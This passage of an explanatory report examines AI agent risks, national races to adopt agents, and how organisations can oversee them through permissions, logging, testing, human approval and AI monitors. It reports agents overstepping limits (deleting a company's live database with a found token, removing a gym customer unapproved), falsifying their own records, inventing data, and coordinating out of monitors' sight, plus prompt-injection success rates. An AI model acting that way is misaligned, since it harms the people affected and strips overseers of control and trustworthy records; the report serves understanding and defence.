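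Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts rated the severity of this risk at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest rating with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With practical, affordable countermeasures, that estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study. The experts may think policy can reduce racing. But a higher initial estimate also has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues described the countermeasures only vaguely, so each expert may have had different ones in mind.

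Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, but the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with the countermeasures in place.

These percentages are beliefs, not measured frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues point out. The study's range of 12.0% to 21.6% around the 16.6% describes only the uncertainty in the panel's average, so adding more experts would narrow it without making the belief more accurate. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad, since either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would qualify. The flash crash of 2010 killed nobody but briefly wiped out about ten times that sum on paper.

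In many of their written comments, the experts mention race pressure and the advantage of moving first. These are informed opinions about why companies might cut safety checks, but they don't identify a company that did. The panel also finished before Anthropic dropped its promise and before either company held back a model, so its ratings don't reflect the best evidence on either side.

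## How does rivalry between states affect the spread of agents?

Governments can speed up the spread of agents in office software by paying firms to adopt them, giving them to their own staff, and postponing rules that would have required more checks first. China, the United States and the European Union each did at least one of these between August 2025 and July 2026, and all three want to lead the world in AI. As with companies, this ambition doesn't prove that any particular decision was a response to a rival.

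### Two races

States compete to build the strongest AI model and to put AI to use throughout their economies, in offices, clinics, factories and tax departments. A country can lead one race and trail in the other, since a firm can use a model that somebody else built. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of the idea of such a race, describes a belief that spread among American officials after ChatGPT came out, that AGI was close and that whichever country reached it first would gain lasting dominance.

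Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption of technology decides national advantage. In the late nineteenth century the United States pulled ahead of Germany, and Ding's explanation is that American manufacturers in many trades took up machine tools and interchangeable parts. A common account, that great powers rise by dominating the newest industry, would have favoured Germany, which led in chemicals. A general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries can use, raises productivity only as it spreads. This takes decades and a large number of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to a particular workplace.

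If Ding is right, a country may gain more from an agent that drafts invoices in a hundred thousand small firms than from a record score on a research benchmark. A government that accepts his argument has a reason to care about which features are added to accounting software.

The Austrian institute oiip disagrees, at least about the United States and China. It considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for them, with the best models, computing power and talent as key factors. American officials are divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, the race is also about adoption, but by customers abroad.

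### China's target for devices and agents

On 26 August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a guideline known as AI Plus. The guideline, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), sets a target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists the six fields the guideline covers: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation.

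The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Australia, points out that China has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. The choice of measure matters because a single figure covers both devices and agents. If 80% of people owned a phone with a built-in AI assistant and 5% had ever let an agent carry out a task, an official could report either number. For comparison, the British government's survey found agents in about 1% of businesses in 2025.

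The same guideline lists "security and controllability" among its opening principles. The State Council also calls for protection against opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination, and for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. None of these safety provisions has a numerical target or a deadline. Once Beijing decides how to count adoption, local officials will be able to show that it rose, but nobody has set a figure that would show whether agents became more controllable.

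### The OpenClaw subsidies

The State Council lets regions carry out AI Plus according to their own conditions, and in March 2026 several chose to promote OpenClaw. On 7 March, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures offering up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in subsidies and financing to companies that built notable OpenClaw applications. It also offered free computing power and cheap offices to "one-person companies", in which agents do work that would otherwise need employees. Baptista reports for Reuters that a district of Wuxi followed two days later with up to 5 million yuan for uses in manufacturing. Both districts presented their drafts as part of AI Plus.

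In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that published draft packages within a single week, offering up to 20 million yuan per recipient. The packages were nearly identical, and Cheng concluded that the districts were competing. One district, Longgang, also held a conference on 14 March where engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed OpenClaw for visitors free of charge (KrASIA, *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*). China's biggest cloud providers had also adopted OpenClaw, and Fortune (2026) names Tencent, Minimax and Moonshot among the firms that released their own versions.

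China's security authorities reacted within days. The national cyber-emergency centre advised government bodies, state enterprises and banks not to install OpenClaw on office computers, because an agent that controls a whole computer can leak whatever is on it. Particle News, relaying a Bloomberg report, says staff had to declare any use at work and might have to uninstall it. Some bans reportedly extended to relatives of military personnel. According to 3DTested's *China restricts OpenClaw on state devices*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance.

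But Beijing did not ban the agent. According to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, the central government had no unified policy and tacitly allowed local experiments to continue. A shopkeeper in Shenzhen could therefore get help installing the agent, even though state bank clerks were not supposed to have it.

Wuxi tried to combine promotion with precaution. Its draft required cloud platforms that supply OpenClaw to block the agent from folders of sensitive data. Because this limits the agent's permissions, it would work even if a hostile email manipulated the model. It would not cover copies that people install on their own computers.

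The episode looks much like a race between firms, except that the competitors were Chinese districts. If Longgang had waited for the security guidelines, start-ups might have gone to Wuxi or Hefei. Such a race can happen without a foreign rival, although national policy set the theme on which the districts competed.

Enthusiasm for OpenClaw in China didn't last. In March it reportedly had more users there than in the United States. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September the United States had more copies in operation, and cites a Chinese technology outlet's explanation that the software was hard to set up and expensive to run. Free installation had removed the setup problem for a day, but users still had to pay for every task the agent performed. A count of installations in March would have shown rapid progress towards the 70% target, even though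 much of that use was about to stop.

### The Pentagon's order to move faster

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior leaders a memo on AI. He told the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

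Hegseth doesn't define "imperfect alignment". An AI researcher would read it as referring to how models behave, but officials also talk about alignment between offices, and the sentence would make sense either way. He is clearer in a later passage, where he lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate. These include slow contracting and hiring, as well as testing, evaluation and certification, and the authorisation a system needs before it may operate. He creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, and tells staff to judge risks "as if we were at war".

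Most of the memo is about fighting and intelligence, but two of its seven lead projects concern ordinary office work. GenAI.mil gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a playbook for the "rapid and secure" development and deployment of agents in the department's routine processes. Each project had six months to give a first demonstration.

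Hegseth also wants arrangements with suppliers that let the department deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. Suppose an office uses an agent to process travel claims, and retesting it with a new model takes six weeks. The office can shorten the test, get the model before the public does, or miss the deadline. Early access would let it meet the deadline without weakening any check. But the department will measure how fast its lead projects deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. These measures don't reward an office for finding a fault that delays its agent.

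The department will also require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. A supplier whose terms forbid certain military uses would have to drop those terms or lose the contract, so the order affects suppliers' restrictions as well as the department's own checks.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence about companies, unusually so, because the head of the organisation cites rivalry as the reason to hurry and describes tests as obstacles to remove. But it is still only an instruction, and legal requirements remain in force. To show that an agent went into use too early, an investigator would need to know which requirements the board has waived, for which systems, and what the full tests would have found.

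Civilian policy has the same theme. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. As Transformer summarises it, the plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure, pressure on US states not to regulate AI, and faster government purchasing. Faster purchasing can bring agents directly into public offices. But the same administration has since delayed the release of some advanced models.

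### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring or medical devices. Makers of these systems must document them, manage the quality of their data, make them robust and allow for human oversight. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under these rules, but one that books meeting rooms would not.

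The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that in July 2025, a year before the main date, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz asked for a two-year pause. They argued that the rules threatened the ability of all industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition", which concerns adoption as much as building models.

In a speech that September, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, supported pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. He preferred to judge models by the risks they had shown in use. He described competitors in the United States and China as "far less constrained", and counted 40 large foundation models from the United States in the previous year, 15 from China and three from the EU (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

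The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) also cites competitiveness, but its main argument is that the technical standards that tell firms how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission called its amendments technical and did not carry out a formal impact assessment. It estimated that they would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs.

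The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Member states approved it on 29 June. In a Council of the EU statement issued that day, *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister from Cyprus called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

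The delay became law when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

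The Act's bans and its duties for makers of general-purpose models already applied and remain in place. The new law relaxes some rules but also adds a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

An exemption for existing systems could encourage early releases. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical agent launched two months later. The exemption may not last long for agents, because their makers change them often. Much will depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

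### Keeping a rival's agents out

Rivalry can also slow the spread of agents. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing described Anthropic's Claude Code as a security back door, while committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American firms that used cheap Chinese models. The warning concerned older versions of the agent. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports the company's reply that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code, although the tool was popular with Chinese developers.

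Such warnings may affect which agents people use more than how many they use. A Chinese developer who gives up Claude Code can switch to a Chinese agent. If the two countries end up with separate models, a flaw in one model is less likely to affect both countries. But their agents will still interact through trade, for instance when a buyer's agent in Chicago negotiates with a supplier's agent in Shenzhen. Distrust of each other's AI will make it harder for the two governments to agree on common rules for such dealings.

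### How much is rivalry to blame?

| Decision | Foreign rivalry in the official reasons | Other motives | Effect on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus, August 2025 | No rival named among its aims | Growth, an ageing population, public services | Safety provisions without targets |
| Chinese districts' OpenClaw subsidies, March 2026 | Not the main reason given | Local industry, competition between districts | National authorities restricted use at work |
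| Pentagon memo, January 2026 | Central, though no country named | Frustration with bureaucracy | Orders the removal of testing and approval barriers |
| EU delay, July 2026 | Competitiveness, with no rival named | Late standards and authorities, cost | Duties postponed by 12 to 16 months |

A government's official reasons for a decision can understate or overstate the role of rivalry. It may leave a rival out of a document for diplomatic reasons, or mention one because that helps to get funding. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that anything gets done if you "attach the word China" to it. It is more useful to ask whether the government would have made the same decision without the rival.

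China would probably have pushed adoption even without rivalry. Transformer describes China's AI Plus plan as a successor to a similar 2015 plan for the internet, with the economy and demographic change as its most urgent concerns. China may have set higher targets because it wants to lead the world in AI.

The Pentagon's urgency would make little sense without adversaries, but it is less clear why it should extend to agents that handle travel claims. A few weeks' delay in a missile-detection system could matter in a war, but the same delay in an office agent hardly could. Hegseth's order covers both kinds of project and so applies the urgency of the first to the second, even though office agents can more easily wait to be tested.

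Rivalry only partly explains Europe's delay. Lawmakers might have delayed the duties even if Europe had no competitors, because firms can't easily comply with rules whose standards don't exist. But they could also have chosen a shorter delay or spent more on finishing the standards. Pressure from companies and from Draghi, who had both cited foreign competition, made the longer delay easier to adopt.

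### Is falling behind dangerous in itself?

Advocates of speed reply that delay also harms people, even if incident reports don't record it. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk the technology poses. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively wins. An army that takes hours to sort intelligence may lose people if its opponent's agents can do it in minutes. Draghi makes a civilian version of the argument, saying that inaction threatens Europe's sovereignty as well as its income.

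The military argument is hard to dismiss, since an army can't choose when its opponent will be ready. But Wang's wording includes "effectively", and a tool that follows instructions hidden in an enemy's document could be worse than no tool. An army finds such faults by testing. Hegseth's memo would be easier to defend if it separated the checks that catch them from those that only take time.

For civilian software, Ding's history is a reason for wide adoption but not for haste. If a technology takes ten years to spread through an economy, a six-month safety review takes a twentieth of that time. A failed launch might delay adoption longer, because people who have lost data to one agent will be slow to try another. OpenClaw's decline in China shows that a fast start may not last, though the decline came from cost and difficulty rather than accidents.

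Rapid adoption may also conflict with sovereignty. Because there are so few European models, a European firm that adopts agents quickly will often end up using American or Chinese ones. Faster adoption may make the firm more productive but also more dependent on foreign suppliers. oiip considers full independence in AI implausible for almost every state, and thinks states can realistically choose only between forms of dependence. On that view, the terms on which a country adopts foreign agents matter at least as much as how fast it adopts them.

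### Does talk of a race create one?

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of an actual race from those of describing AI development as a race. It warns that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The description can have these effects even if it is inaccurate. If American officials believe that China is rushing towards AGI, they speed up. Chinese officials see this and decide to speed up too, which makes the original belief true. As in the models of competing firms, each side responds to what it thinks the other is doing.

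Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the supposed race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. American companies have used the idea of a race to argue for what they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead.

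*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies use the idea of an arms race to discard risk thresholds that the United States established in the nuclear age, and that this weakens the security it is supposed to protect. Hegseth's memo, written nine months later, fits this pattern because he both calls AI an arms race and treats certification as a barrier.

This case has gaps. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and China's smaller spending on it may reflect a shortage of advanced chips as much as a lack of interest. A company that profits from a warning may still be right. The evidence that American rhetoric changes Chinese behaviour is also thin. Sacks recalls a participant at a Shanghai conference saying that the opening line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue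 for safety guardrails, but this is one person's account, and the two governments have since begun talks on AI.

The criticism also applies much better to the race for AGI than to the race for adoption. China's 70% adoption target is real, however officials end up measuring it. But adoption has to be a race only if one country's gain is another's loss. That can be true of weapons and export markets, but an agent that saves a dentist in Wuxi an hour of paperwork takes nothing away from a dentist in Ohio.

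## What oversight can an organisation exercise over its own agents?

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can restrict or stop any of them, whatever its competitors and its government are doing. Reid and colleagues divide the use of that power into four practices. Authorisation keeps each agent within powers that a responsible person has granted. Attribution traces an outcome back to the agents and people behind it. Evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose, before and after release. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and intervene. Firms already do versions of all four with employees, but agents work faster, miss the same errors as one another and are not deterred by the threat of dismissal.

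### Permissions that shrink along the chain

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car rental firms. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token, which works much like a password, that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later the founder was still restoring service.

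An agent's real permissions include those granted by every password it can find. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have kept the live data safe, however badly the agent reasoned.

When one agent passes work to another, the second should have less authority than the first. Suppose a finance agent may read all supplier records and prepare payments of up to €5,000. It starts a helper to check one invoice, and the helper may read only that supplier's record, for ten minutes. If the helper starts its own helper, the new agent can get no more access than the first helper has. A malicious instruction in the invoice might fool either helper, but neither can prepare a payment.

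An agent with few permissions can also send requests to one with many. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive action instead of once at the start. If at 11:00 a manager withdraws permission for a payment, a chain of agents that started work at 10:00 should fail the check when it tries to make the payment at 11:30. Under this rule, a message from another agent counts as a request and never as proof that a person agreed.

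Instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, models that summarised meetings for several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks, even though their prompts included explicit privacy instructions. A safer design keeps the information away from the model. The agent writes a placeholder, such as "salary of employee 14", and an ordinary program fills in the figure only if the recipient is allowed to see it.

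Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful. An agent that can't see salaries, for example, can't detect that one of them has an extra zero. Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Rebuilding what happened

After a failure, an investigator needs to know which agent did what, and for whom. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. If ten copies share one account, or an agent uses an employee's login, the investigator can't tell from the records which of them acted. The log should include each agent's actions, the messages it exchanged and its intermediate results.

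A complete record of messages may not reveal an agent's mistake. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Every message in the log is accurate, so the error appears only if the log also records what the booking agent assumed. A form with a compulsory field for the departure airport would have prevented the mistake, because the booking agent would have had to ask.

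Files also need a record of their origin. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, would have let the agents or their supervisors tell it from a real contact list.

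The harness, not the agent, should write the log, because an agent may try to falsify its own records, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, though it may not match the strategy the agent followed. A full log contains copies of whatever the agents read, including customers' emails, so the firm has one more sensitive database to protect.

Some outcomes can't be traced to a single mistake. When two calendar assistants keep moving each other's meetings, for example, each step in the log will look reasonable. Reid and colleagues suggest making a particular role, such as the system's owner, responsible for the result in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a decisive error.

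### Testing the system, then releasing it in stages

Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when combined, so the firm has to test them together, in the configuration it will use and over many rounds. Reid and colleagues advise starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few possible actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also introduce faults on purpose, such as disconnecting a helper, corrupting an intermediate result or delaying a reply, and watch whether the rest of the system contains the fault or spreads it.

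No firm can test everything a multi-agent system might do. Ten agents with five possible states each have nearly ten million combined states, and the same starting point can lead to different results on different runs. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between the simplified simulations researchers now use and real deployments. System tests are worth doing because they can catch failures that single-agent tests can't, but passing them is weak evidence of safety.

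Staged release covers part of the gap by using real work as the last test. Suppose a firm first gives ten employees an agent each, and each agent handles 20 tasks a day. If a serious mistake happens once in 1,000 tasks, the firm needs about 3,000 tasks, or 15 working days, for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The trial is much less informative about interactions between agents. If 10 of 200 agents (5%) are in the trial, it covers only 45 of the 19,900 possible pairs, or about 0.2%. A clash between two agents may therefore first appear when nearly everyone has an agent. Launching in several stages is better than running a single trial and then launching fully, as long as the firm can still reverse each stage.

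Such caution can also stop a project altogether. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never leave the experimental phase, because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Organisations usually respond by narrowing the agent until someone can list them, which removes many of the uses that made it attractive. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent more like an apprentice, who earns wider duties through a record of good work. However, an agent's underlying model may be replaced overnight, which could make its past record less relevant.

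### Alarms, limits and the stop button

Checks that need little computation can run all the time. At each handover, a program can test whether a date is in the right format or an amount is within the normal range, and alert someone if it isn't. Limits on spending and on the rate of actions need no judgement. A faulty purchasing agent that places a €20 order every ten seconds would spend €7,200 in an hour, but a daily limit of €500 stops it after about four minutes. The firm also needs a limit for all its agents combined, since 200 agents with the same fault could spend €100,000 before each reached its own limit. These limits slow nothing down until an agent reaches them, but an agent with no fault will also reach them on a busy day.

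A stop command has to reach every helper an agent has started. Otherwise the helpers may keep running after their coordinator has stopped, without anyone knowing. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the command down the chain and, as a fallback, giving every agent a time limit and capping the number of helpers. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches, rollback and proper decommissioning, because a retired agent may leave behind access that still works.

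Stopping agents is easier than recognising that they need to be stopped. The UK's AI Security Institute ended its July test within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the unsanctioned actions had started three days earlier. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and has the authority to act.

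A firm has to prepare in advance if it wants to undo an agent's actions. It can save the state of a long task at intervals and return to the last good version, but the saved copies must be out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS's backups evidently were not. It can also hold emails and payments for a few minutes so they can still be cancelled. The delay matters little for a supplier's invoice but a lot to a customer waiting in a chat window.

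### Can people approve everything?

Human approval, which looks like the most natural safeguard, can take a lot of staff time. If an office has 200 agents and each asks for approval ten times a day, spending 30 seconds on each request takes 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, more than two people could do in eight-hour days without a break. Thirty seconds is enough to read a payment request, but hardly enough to open the invoice and compare the bank details.

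| What people review | Requests a day | Time for each | Attention needed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, quickly | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Every request, with the documents behind it | 2,000 | 3 minutes | 100 hours |
| One plan from each agent | 200 | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| Only the riskiest 5% of requests | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

Real users don't keep up this effort. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

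Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to measure attention directly. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

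The testers were working on someone else's code in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic, which used the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic checker, also had a commercial interest in it. Still, 13.6% is too far from a useful safeguard for these weaknesses to easily explain the gap.

People review commands better when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two threats in three, and 7% of players approved everything. As Wauters points out, about a third of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. An office reviewer, by contrast, may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one. Suspicion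 can also lead reviewers to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the products are more at fault than the people using them. Developers urge users to double-check the agent's work but give them almost none of the tools they need to do so. Long use of automation also weakens the skills that checking requires, so a reviewer may get worse at the job over the years as well as within a single day.

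Reid and colleagues suggest several remedies. A firm can limit the number of reviews per person and slow the agents down when requests exceed it. It can add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as the experiment did. It can also reserve some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. All of these take time, and the first gives up some of the speed the firm bought the agents for. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) calls human review of every command the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

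Reviewing only the riskiest requests makes the load manageable, but it may not be enough. More than four in five of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through even early in a session, when they were fresh. Reviewers probably also need to know that a request is unusual, see the evidence and have time to read it.

### Ten agents, or agents that watch agents

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) for having fewer of them. He says a human can stay in the loop only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that the law should ban large swarms. He points to OpenAI's July incident, in which 1,200 agents were running.

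Davenport offers no measurement to support the number, and the number of agents is only a rough guide to how much work it takes to supervise them. At 30 seconds per check, ten agents that each ask for ten approvals a day need 50 minutes of supervision. If each takes 1,000 actions that should be checked, they need 83 hours. Two hundred agents that only draft invoices may be easier to supervise than either group, because an employee has to look at each draft before it goes any further. A limit of ten would also be hard to apply in a firm where 200 employees have one assistant each, because every employee could watch their own assistant while nobody watched what passed between the assistants.

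The alternative is to have AI systems monitor the agents. Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that relies on agents to monitor one another, although the researchers concede that doing this is an important unsolved problem. The automatic checker in Claude Code, a simple form of AI monitoring already in wide use, blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval.

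This checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised that share to just under 90%. Suppose two of the office's 2,000 daily requests are dangerous. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers would let through eight or nine in a five-day week, while the checker would let through about one.

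The evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own settings. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker, although users may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also found that business users of the checker complete about 25% more code changes, but keen programmers may be quicker to adopt it.

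A test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, is more useful because it tried the same attacks with and without a checker. Prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% of attempts when the agent had full access, and in 5.8% when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was on. They succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in only 0.09% of attempts without a checker and in none with one, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Anthropic commissioned this test too, and the attacks had been prepared against one of its older models.

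The main weakness of AI watchers is that they may fail in the same way as the agents they watch. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A firm can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by using a watcher from a different developer. The agents in the AI Village came from several companies and still treated the same nonexistent list as real.

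A checker that looks at one action at a time may also miss what a group is doing. A note asking for a file looks harmless, and so does a reply that supplies it. OpenAI's message board grew out of exchanges like these. A monitor would have to follow the traffic among all the agents to notice it, and that is much closer to the unsolved problem than to what current products do.

For now, the most defensible arrangement is for software to enforce fixed limits, a model to screen routine actions, and people to focus on the few decisions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

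### What the official guidance asks for

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published joint advice for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks, with strict permissions, firm identity management and continuous monitoring. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be less risky. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that a person should still approve high-impact actions.

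Singapore's government is more permissive. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May and June. The framework is meant to let organisations adopt agents "with greater confidence". IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that this approval still works. Firms can monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how fast they respond, because a reviewer who answers every request in two seconds isn't checking them.

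Neither document is binding. The Five Eyes agencies phrase theirs as recommendations. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm can therefore ignore the advice without breaking a rule, though it may find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

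The Five Eyes agencies' guidance and IMDA's framework recommend most of the same measures, but IMDA's would let agents do more. A firm that strictly followed the Five Eyes guidance could use an agent to sort its mail but would hesitate to let one handle payroll. Under IMDA's framework it could do both, provided it limited the payroll agent's permissions and required a person to approve any irreversible step. Given the evidence on human approval, that second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, and the audits IMDA calls for are the most important part of its framework for firms to carry out.

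### Beyond the organisation's reach

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change. Although the user could switch off the assistant, only the gym could put the customer back on the list.

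Most of an organisation's controls apply only to its own agents. It can log every message its agent sends to a supplier's agent, but it can't see how the supplier's agent interprets it, test that agent, or revoke its permissions. Once the organisation's agent has accepted an offer or handed over data, undoing this requires the supplier's cooperation or legal action.

An organisation also has little control over the model its agents run on. It can choose its supplier, test each new version and sometimes delay an update, but it can't retrain the model or repair a blind spot that many other customers share. Oversight depends partly on the supplier too, because no customer alone can keep an agent's reasoning readable. Investigators can read it today because models learned from human language, but Reid and colleagues warn that training for speed and performance may push models towards forms of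 reasoning that people can't follow.

An organisation doesn't know whom its agent will meet on the open internet. It can restrict the agent to a list of approved websites, but the agent would then miss most of what it could have found. The organisation still can't control what those websites will later contain, or whether the customers in its service chat are people.

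## What would governments and shared institutions have to do?

When a traveller's assistant turned down a free hotel room and the employer paid for another, neither the airline nor the employer could see the whole exchange. Reid and colleagues find that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close gaps of this kind, though they make no policy recommendations. Proposals for closing these gaps should do two things, and few current ones do both. They have to cover failures that happen between organisations. They should also remove the advantage a firm gains by skipping its safety checks, because otherwise careful firms will keep losing sales to firms that skip them.

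### Whose agent is this?

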